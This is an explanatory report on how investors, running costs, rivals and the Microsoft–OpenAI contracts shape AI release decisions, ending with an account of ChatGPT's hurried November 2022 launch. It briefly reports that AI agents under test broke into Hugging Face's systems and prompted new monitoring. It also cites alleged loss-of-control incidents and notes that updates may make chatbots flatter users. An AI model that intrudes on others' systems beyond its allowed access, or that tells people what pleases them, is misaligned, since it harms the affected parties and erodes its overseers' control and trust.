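# Commercial pressure on AI release decisions: free chatbots, the cost of running them, and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

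## How a chatbot is paid for and who decides when it is released

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products run on large language models, which are software that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next. Companies that train models among the most capable of their time are called frontier labs. OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Google could pay for its models from its existing advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business and turned to outside investors, including Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019.

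These companies also believe their models could do serious harm, so they test them before release. Testing takes staff and computing power, and a model still in testing earns nothing. Commercial pressure on release decisions is the influence that this lost income, investors and rivals have on what a lab releases, when it releases it, and how much safety work it does first.

### Training and inference

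A lab buys computing for two purposes, training and inference. Training creates the model. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its predictions improve. The lab pays for training before it has anything to sell, and the cost is the same whether a thousand people or a billion later use the model. Inference means running the trained model to answer users. Every answer uses computing that the lab must pay for, and long answers use more than short ones. Labs measure this use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words.

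Most software has only the first kind of cost. Once a company has written a word processor, one more user costs it almost nothing, so it can give the program away to millions of people and work out later how to make money from them. A lab that gives away a chatbot pays for every question users ask, so its costs rise as the chatbot becomes more popular.

Some safety work is also a recurring expense. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added software to monitor its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for this monitoring at about 20%. This kind of safeguard adds to running costs after launch, whereas a test before launch takes time and money only once.

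### Who pays

Investors buy a share of the company and want it to gain value, so they usually want the company to grow. OpenAI became a more conventional company in October 2025, mainly to attract more private investment, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. By early February 2026, OpenAI was in talks for another $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and stood to receive up to $60 billion in total from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. A stock market listing gives a company access to even more money. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

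Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing, and Nvidia makes chips, so part of what they invest in AI labs is likely to return to them as sales. Cloud credits make the link direct, because the cloud company gives the lab computing on its own machines instead of cash. The company wants those machines in use, and often wants the lab's models for its own products as well.

Chatbot subscribers pay a monthly fee and want the best model available with few limits on its use. Most chatbots also have a free tier, which anyone can use without paying, usually with a cap on the number or length of requests. Some free users later subscribe. Software developers pay by the token for an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive its answer. They want low prices and a model that behaves consistently over time. Advertisers, where a lab allows them, want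 a large audience that spends a long time using the chatbot.

### From finished model to public release

Labs publish safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the steps of a release decision in unusual detail. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but this version is still a usable guide to the process.

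The release process starts when the developers are content to stop training a model. Under the framework, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. If the results leave doubt, they can add what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies with outside evaluators. Deep dives take far longer, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason for relying on tests that it can run quickly and often. A company can also shorten testing without weakening it by paying for more testers and more computing power to run the same tests.

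The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that insults its users, invents facts or flatters a person in distress falls well short of this definition, and OpenAI deals with such faults under other policies.

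To fix problems, developers may then train the model to refuse certain requests, use other software to monitor for misuse, or limit who gets access. Each fix takes time, and some make the product less pleasant to use or more expensive to run, so the company can save time and money by launching with a known weakness and planning to fix it later. The advisory group reviews a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones.

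The advisory group cannot stop a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members to one-year terms and provides the resources for its work. OpenAI says its leadership may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The executive who answers to investors for revenue therefore also weighs the safety advice, and the only formal check is the board, whose directors must learn of a problem before they can act on it.

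Finally, the lab chooses how widely to release the model. It can give everyone access at once, or stage the release by starting with a small group of users, watching what they do and then widening access. OpenAI calls its policy of releasing successive models "iterative deployment" and has long argued that both the public and the company learn from it. In a staged release, the lab loses sales while access is limited, and a rival may reach the wider public first.

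OpenAI has since moved part of the release decision earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own employees, and use by outsiders), with a safety review before a model may move from one to the next. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

### Four routes for commercial pressure

The need for capital is the most general commercial pressure. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, said that it expected to need "substantial resources" and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that holds both beliefs has to raise a great deal of money, and then raise more as the cutting edge moves. It therefore has reason to show investors a successful product before the next funding round, and to fear a delay during one. The Fletcher School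 expected a stock market listing to add to the pressure to make money for shareholders.

A lab may also hurry because it fears that a rival will launch first. In an early and much-quoted statement of this fear, OpenAI's Charter warned that the late stages of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers only the final stage of the race to AGI, not ordinary product launches, where labs already have only small leads over one another. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model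 to January* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

OpenAI's rules formally take rivals' releases into account. If another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. A sensible argument for this is that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once another developer has released it. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to the conduct of its least careful competitor, without specifying how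 much more protective OpenAI's safeguards must be.

A partner's product schedule creates a different kind of pressure, because the partner has a contract with the lab. A software company that has paid for access to a model will plan products around it, setting launch dates and arranging advertising and sales staff. If the model needs another two months, the partner bears much of the cost of the delay and will presumably complain to the lab. The partner may also put the model into its own product, and the partner, rather than the lab, may then decide when that product is ready for release.

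Measures of user growth mostly affect decisions made after the first release. A lab updates its chatbot many times a year and compares versions by how many people come back, how long they stay, and which of two answers they prefer. People may well prefer the answer that agrees with them, so an update can improve every number the product team follows and still make the chatbot worse for some users, without anyone having decided to give up safety for profit.

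### Forces in the other direction

A careless release can lose a company money through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are a plaintiff's claims, but a lawsuit is expensive and drives away customers even before a verdict. Laws now affect releases too. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian and European Union rules. Under the framework, the company does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. OpenAI makes that assessment itself and consults outside experts when it chooses to.

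When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, when they make decisions on safety and security. On paper, this keeps shareholders' interests out of the release decisions discussed here. It is less clear how the rule would work if a director sincerely believed that the mission needed the revenue.

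Customers who pay for reliability can penalize a lab that releases a model too soon. A bank that builds a service on an API, for example, loses money when the model misbehaves and can switch to another provider. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that market demand or the fear of costly regulation may give labs a profit motive for safety, but thinks fierce competition may distort the calculation. Customers also demand some kinds of safety more than others. The bank notices wrong answers and outages, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, since the harm would fall mostly on other people.

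Finally, revenue pays for safety research. Much of that research needs access to the most capable models and large amounts of computing, which a lab without income could not afford for long. Mathur reported that after its listing, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. But the sales that pay those employees depend on a steady supply of new models.

### What would count as evidence

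A company can be under all of this pressure and still not release anything too early. Showing that the pressure changed a decision requires evidence that the company skipped, shortened or overruled a step in the sequence, and that it did so for a commercial reason. Test dates, published safety reports and testers' accounts can show that a step was changed. Evidence of the reason is harder to find, and usually comes from internal messages, sworn testimony or people who were present when the decision was made.

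A fast release does not meet this test. When OpenAI issued its framework in April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Both accounts could be true. An automated test may do in an afternoon what took a team a week, or it may miss what the team would have found, and an outsider cannot tell which from the number of days a review took.

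Changes of wording are even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and that this worried people because investors with a share of the profits now sat on the board. But the new wording is nearly the same as the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter, which also lacks "safely" ("safe and beneficial" appears in the next sentence). The edit may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not identify a model that was released too soon.

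Release decisions are hardest to judge when motives are mixed. An executive may sincerely believe that only public use will reveal a model's faults, while investors are also waiting for a launch. The release date alone is consistent with either motive. Better evidence comes from what the people involved wrote to one another beforehand, and from whether they waited when a safety team asked for more time.

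## The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has been OpenAI's largest investor since 2019, and until January 2025 it was also the company's exclusive cloud supplier. It sells OpenAI's models to other businesses, builds them into its own software and competes with OpenAI for many of the same customers. Like any shareholder, Microsoft gains from a release if OpenAI becomes more valuable, but it also gains when OpenAI's users need more computing and when a new model gives it something to advertise in its own products.

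### Microsoft's doubts before it invested

The partnership grew out of a disagreement over a discount on cloud computing. OpenAI was already a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, when its co-founder Sam Altman asked for far more computing in 2017. Altman estimated that it would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices, according to Windows Central. Microsoft's internal emails about the request became public in 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder. Jason Zander, who then ran Azure, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the deal made financial sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue by itself. GeekWire reported that Microsoft declined, and that OpenAI went to Google for the computing it used to train a program to play the video game Dota 2.

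By January 2018, Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a larger deal. Nadella wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it could help Microsoft "get ahead" if OpenAI shared it, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026). Musk had told him that OpenAI felt close to a breakthrough in AGI, but Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reported that Nadella's senior colleagues doubted it.

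Microsoft's executives worried more about Amazon, Azure's main competitor. Tanzer warned that OpenAI's staff had been visiting the area around Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as just a supplier of interchangeable chips. But he thought OpenAI was recruiting well and would become an influential voice in AI, and he feared that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure. He was not sure that preventing this was worth the price.

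In these emails Microsoft's executives weighed sales, publicity and access to useful research. By 2019 they had another reason to invest. In *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) reported that Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI. Microsoft therefore invested in OpenAI partly to catch up with its rivals, which gave it little reason to be patient about products.

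### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not offer investors a return. In March 2019 it created a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their investment. For the earliest investors the cap was 100 times, so it would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

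In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling its technology. In announcing the deal, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would have meant changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. OpenAI thus presented the partnership as protection from commercial pressure, because Microsoft would look after the customers while OpenAI did research. In September 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that year, while OpenAI continued to sell access to it through an API.

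Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and about $10 billion in January 2023, according to The Indian Express. By then the division of labour had broken down, because ChatGPT, less than two months old, had given OpenAI a hugely popular product of its own. OpenAI (2023) described the new investment only as "multi-year, multi-billion dollar". Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research, API and products, and Microsoft would build larger supercomputers for OpenAI. OpenAI stressed that it was still a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit, and said this structure let it raise capital while still putting safety first.

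Microsoft has paid this money in instalments. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quoted a filing in which Microsoft put its total commitment at $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by 30 September 2025. That left about $1.4 billion unpaid more than two years after the last big investment. The unpaid balance may give Microsoft some extra influence, although the quoted passage mentions no conditions on the remaining payments.

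Six agreements set the main terms of the partnership.

| Date | Money | Microsoft's position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Exclusive cloud supplier and preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology | Gets capital and computing; licenses only technology short of AGI |
| 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion (press figure) | No detailed terms public | Gets more capital |
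| January 2023 | Microsoft invests about $10 billion (press figure) | Exclusive cloud supplier for research, API and products; uses the models in its own software | Gets larger supercomputers; stays under nonprofit control |
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises new Azure purchases (sum not public) | Right of first refusal on new computing capacity | May go elsewhere if Microsoft declines |
| October 2025 | OpenAI promises to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Stake of about 27%; licence to models and products until 2032; API sales only on Azure until AGI | Becomes a public benefit corporation; may buy computing from anyone |
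| April 2026 | OpenAI pays a revenue share until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying one | Non-exclusive licence until 2032; products ship first on Azure | May sell all its products on any cloud |

### How the contracts tie research to sales

OpenAI had to buy its computing from Azure, so much of Microsoft's investment came back as sales, and Microsoft also kept its stake. Investing a billion dollars therefore cost Microsoft well under a billion, after counting its profit margin on those sales.

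Exclusivity meant that OpenAI could train its next model only if Microsoft had built enough data centres. A cloud company builds data centres when it expects to sell the computing power, so the pace of OpenAI's research depended partly on Microsoft's forecast of demand for AI products. Relations between the companies became strained as OpenAI's needs outgrew Microsoft's capacity, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

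The licence also connects the companies once a model is finished. Microsoft used OpenAI's technology in GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and in its Designer app, and offered the models to business customers through the Azure OpenAI Service. It soon added the technology to its search engine, Bing. A delay at OpenAI could therefore disrupt the launch plans of several Microsoft products at once.

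OpenAI described these products both as a source of income and as a way to make AI safer. In its 2023 statement, it called learning from real-world use "a critical part" of developing safe and useful AI, and gave this as a reason for deploying its technology with Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI have published few details of how they divide the proceeds, and the best-known figures come from the press. Semafor reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and would then hold a 49% stake. Many later accounts said only that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake before the latest funding rounds at 32.5%, counting its holding as if Microsoft had converted it into ordinary shares. This does not prove Semafor's report wrong, because the 49% was a claim on capped profits rather than a share of ownership.

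OpenAI also pays Microsoft a fixed share of its revenue. Both companies acknowledge this arrangement, but neither has confirmed the usual figure of 20%, which comes from press reports.

A revenue share puts more pressure on a lab than a profit share does. Suppose OpenAI charges a subscriber $20 and spends $17 answering that person's questions, which leaves $3. A profit share would take part of the $3, so the sale would still make money. A 20% revenue share takes $4, so the sale loses $1. OpenAI would have to raise the price, cut the cost of each answer or attract customers who pay more. Since OpenAI was making losses, it would have owed little or nothing under a profit share for years, but it owed the revenue share from the first sale.

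### The AGI clause

According to OpenAI's published description of its structure, its contracts with Microsoft licensed only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This limit was meant to stop an investor from acquiring the technology that OpenAI considered most important and most dangerous.

In principle, this was a strong safeguard. If the board believed a model was too powerful to hand to a company with products to sell, it could declare AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the model. In practice, the clause also gave both companies a financial interest in the scientific question of whether a model was AGI. Regardless of what the model could do, OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain by disputing it.

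The Charter's definition of AGI does not specify a test, which left plenty of room for such a dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed to a financial threshold: OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. If that report is correct, a highly capable and dangerous model that made no money would not have counted as AGI, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it.

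Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board no longer has the final say on whether the company has reached AGI. OpenAI may still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts must verify the claim. The statement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them. Verification would also change less than before, because Microsoft's licence to models and products now runs until 2032 and includes models developed after AGI. The licence covers those models "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase that OpenAI did not define.

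Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. These rights cover models that OpenAI uses only internally or for research. Under the October terms, the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API would also end once the panel verified AGI.

The April 2026 amendment removed more of the clause. In the joint announcement, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, interpreted this as removing the AGI condition on the revenue share. OpenAI can therefore no longer end its payments by declaring AGI, and API exclusivity has also ended. The announcement does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so it is unclear whether a finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's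 access to those methods.

These changes probably made disputes less likely, because less money depends on the word. They also removed a power that the nonprofit's board once had over its largest partner. Until 2032, a board that wants to keep a finished model from Microsoft on safety grounds must either rely on the unspecified guardrails or not release the model to anyone.

### Why the terms loosened

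By 2025, OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Microsoft could supply and more money than Microsoft was providing. That January, the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with SoftBank and the software company Oracle.

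OpenAI also wanted to replace its capped-profit company with one in which investors could hold ordinary shares. SoftBank had made some of its promised investment depend on this change, and OpenAI first had to settle its disagreements with Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*. Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed its agreement to raise money from other investors. Their negotiations lasted almost a year.

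In the settlement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the cap on investors' returns was removed. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the nonprofit received about 26%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not say over how many years, but the total is more than ten years of OpenAI's revenue, even at the $24 billion a year that Tom's Hardware reported the following April. OpenAI can meet this commitment only by growing quickly or raising more money from investors, which makes it harder to hold back a finished model that it could sell.

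Some of the smaller terms concern releases. OpenAI announced that it was "now able" to release open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) if they met certain capability criteria. It could also offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. The wording suggests that earlier contracts had limited what OpenAI could release and to whom, for reasons unrelated to safety. The limit on open-weight models cannot have been absolute, since OpenAI had published two in August 2025.

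Microsoft may now also pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within computing thresholds, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train today's leading models. Microsoft could therefore compete with OpenAI to build AGI while remaining its shareholder, supplier and customer.

The October agreement lasted six months. In February 2026, Amazon said that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API and hinted that it might challenge the deal, but it did not go to court. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft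 stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products that it resells, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explained. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage until 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

The cap gives OpenAI some relief by limiting what it can owe. But Microsoft kept one right that affects the timing of releases. OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. The announcement does not specify how long Azure's head start will last, but other cloud companies that sell OpenAI's models will want it to be short.

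### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for the year to June 2026, CentrumXP reported. The total was $24.1 billion, covering both Azure services and the revenue share. In a filing of 28 October 2026, Microsoft reported about $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September, nearly 11% of its total revenue of $92.3 billion, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That is about two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the year to June. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier services, up from $6 billion in June.

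Microsoft does not report its cloud sales to OpenAI separately from its share of OpenAI's revenue, but leaked documents suggest that cloud sales make up most of its revenue from OpenAI. The documents put Microsoft's net receipts from the revenue share at $866 million for the first nine months of 2025, or less than $100 million a month. Microsoft's total revenue from OpenAI averaged about $2 billion a month over the year to June 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap only in part and the leaked figure is net of what Microsoft was then paying OpenAI. Still, the revenue share would have had to grow many times over to account for even half of the later monthly total.

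Microsoft is both a supplier to OpenAI and a shareholder in it, and these roles give it somewhat different interests. Suppose OpenAI spends $100 on Azure to answer people who use ChatGPT for free, and earns nothing from them. Microsoft receives $100 in sales, less the cost of running the machines, while its stake of about 24% exposes it to only about $24 of OpenAI's loss. As long as Microsoft makes a reasonable margin on computing and OpenAI can find new investors, heavy use of a free product can be good for Microsoft even when it is bad for OpenAI.

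Microsoft's accounts show how differently the two roles have turned out. As a part-owner of OpenAI, Microsoft records a share of the company's profits and losses. Its investment lost $1.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and $4.8 billion in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). It gained $6.5 billion in the 2026 financial year, mainly from the restructuring rather than from OpenAI's business. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% after the restructuring to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. Microsoft did not explain the fall, but existing owners' percentages usually shrink when a company issues shares to new investors.

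Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other, and Microsoft's shareholders would notice the effect if OpenAI stopped releasing models for a year. In its accounts to March 2026, Microsoft reported that no single customer brought in more than 10% of its revenue, but OpenAI appears to have passed that threshold by September. By June 2026, Microsoft also had $678 billion of signed commercial business that it had yet to deliver. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services equals more than a third of that amount.

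### What competition authorities found

Two competition authorities have examined how much influence this gives Microsoft. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using nonpublic information obtained through the agency's legal powers. The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and rights to a share of revenue, as well as certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

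The report used confidential material to confirm that investments in these deals regularly returned to the investor as cloud purchases. It described risks to competition but did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The staff also did not ask whether a cloud company had ever used its rights to hurry a release.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could investigate the partnership as a merger only if Microsoft had gained a new level of control over OpenAI. The lowest level in British law, material influence, means that one company can affect another's commercial policy without being able to dictate it. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy, so the CMA had no power to investigate. A CMA official added that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

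The CMA's finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy is the more useful one for judging releases, because commercial policy includes what a company sells and when. But the finding concerns Microsoft's ability to influence such decisions, and does not show that it hastened the release of any particular model.

### The arguments over Microsoft's money

Nadella defended the partnership in court on 11 May 2026. He said he was proud that Microsoft "took the risk when no one else was willing to sponsor this fledgling lab". He said the investments were not donations and had had a commercial purpose from the start. Microsoft had given OpenAI steep discounts on computing because it expected the publicity to be worth the cost. He answered the charge that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by saying that the nonprofit had itself approved the for-profit company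 and would benefit "if the pie became larger".

The sums involved support much of this. Musk's donations came to $38 million, while the computing that Altman wanted in 2017 had a list price of about $300 million, nearly eight times as much. Gifts on that scale probably could not have paid for the models that followed. OpenAI's value did grow. If Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion in October 2025, the nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion. The claim that nobody else was willing is weaker, since Microsoft's own executives had feared losing OpenAI to Amazon.

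Musk told the court that the size of the 2023 investment had convinced him that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. "I was concerned they were really trying to steal the charity," he said. His lawyers relied on an email from March 2018 in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans. GeekWire reported that Scott could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw the conflict a year before his company invested, but Scott did not speak for the donors, so it does not show that OpenAI had deceived anyone. Musk, who has his own AI company, xAI, would gain if the court weakened OpenAI.

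Another criticism concerns the quality of Microsoft's revenue. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70% and noted that Microsoft was partly financing its largest AI customer. This was a fair description of the early years, but Microsoft's financing explains much less of the recent revenue. OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in a single year, almost twice what Microsoft had committed to it since 2019, so most of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. If those investors lost confidence, Microsoft's sales would suffer along with OpenAI's research, so both companies have reason to keep showing investors new products.

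In 2019, OpenAI said it was taking Microsoft's money so that it would not have to build a product. Within four years it had one of the most widely used products in the world, and Microsoft was entitled to a share of the sales. Microsoft may not be the main cause of this change. Any investor able to pay for OpenAI's computing would probably have wanted something similar, and OpenAI's 2026 deal with Amazon followed the same pattern. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips.

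## The free release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a public website, free to anyone who signed up. The company had sold access to similar models since 2020, mainly to software developers. It prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks, and few of its staff expected much from it. Journalists have since reported that Altman ordered the launch because he feared Anthropic would release a chatbot first. OpenAI presented the launch as a step in its policy of iterative deployment.

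### The shelved chatbot

Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, traced the project to early 2022. GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and one team at OpenAI hoped to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A chatbot seemed a good place to try this because people's replies would show where it had gone wrong.

The first testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman said of the general chatbot in a Forbes interview that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. According to Forbes, Altman and his colleagues had shelved it that autumn.

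OpenAI was also preparing GPT-4, a much more capable model. At one point its officials considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a June 2026 Reuters article republished by Inside Retail. So OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot within months anyway, but in November it decided to release one about three and a half months earlier, with an older model.

### Two weeks in November

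According to the Reuters article in Inside Retail, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back for safety research and released it only the following spring.

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, has said that the team needed ten days from the decision to the launch, which would put the decision at about 20 November. In *Inside ChatGPT*, a 2025 podcast interview, Rachitsky described Turley as a member of the original hackathon team, a group that builds a working program in a few days. The team added a chat window to a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its main training early in 2022, so it did not have to train a new large model.

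The speed affected what went into the product. In an OpenAI podcast (2025), Turley said the team left out a record of past conversations even though it thought people would want one. The team also discussed whether two more weeks would give it a better model. Turley was glad they had not waited, because they wanted feedback quickly and the holidays were close. Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, who was at OpenAI at the time, remembered that products that were not released by a certain point in November tended to slip to February.

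Around 29 November, the team dropped the planned name, "Chat with GPT-3.5". That night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled that Sutskever found perhaps five answers acceptable, and that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. Sutskever seems to have been testing whether the chatbot was good enough to interest anyone. Chen and Turley did not describe a similar last-minute check on safety.

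Altman announced the release on Twitter the next day as "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Employees called it a "low-key research preview", a phrase that became such a joke that they had it on laptop stickers. The modesty was sincere. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, told MIT Technology Review for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that OpenAI had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

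The label also meant users should expect faults and outages. OpenAI promised free use only "during the research preview", so it could charge for the product later. But a preview normally has a limited audience, and this one was open to anyone who signed up. Rachitsky listed the lack of a waiting list among the "accidental decisions" behind ChatGPT's success. OpenAI prepared for the release as it would for an experiment, even though it set no limit on the number of users.

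### The evidence for the rumour

The claim that OpenAI timed the release out of fear of Anthropic comes from unnamed people. Reuters cited four, and an earlier article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic (November 2023) drew on ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Some of the same people may have spoken to both, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. The Reuters sources were also describing events more than three years old. Hao returned to the launch in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), but OpenAI declined to take part, so the book lacks the company's side.

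OpenAI's executives have given other reasons under their own names. Brockman told Kahn that the company released the chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary" after the expert chatbots had failed. Forbes added that image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made the public much more interested in AI. Turley mentioned the holidays. Any of these explanations could be true, but executives have an obvious reason not to mention a rival, since OpenAI's Charter warns against racing.

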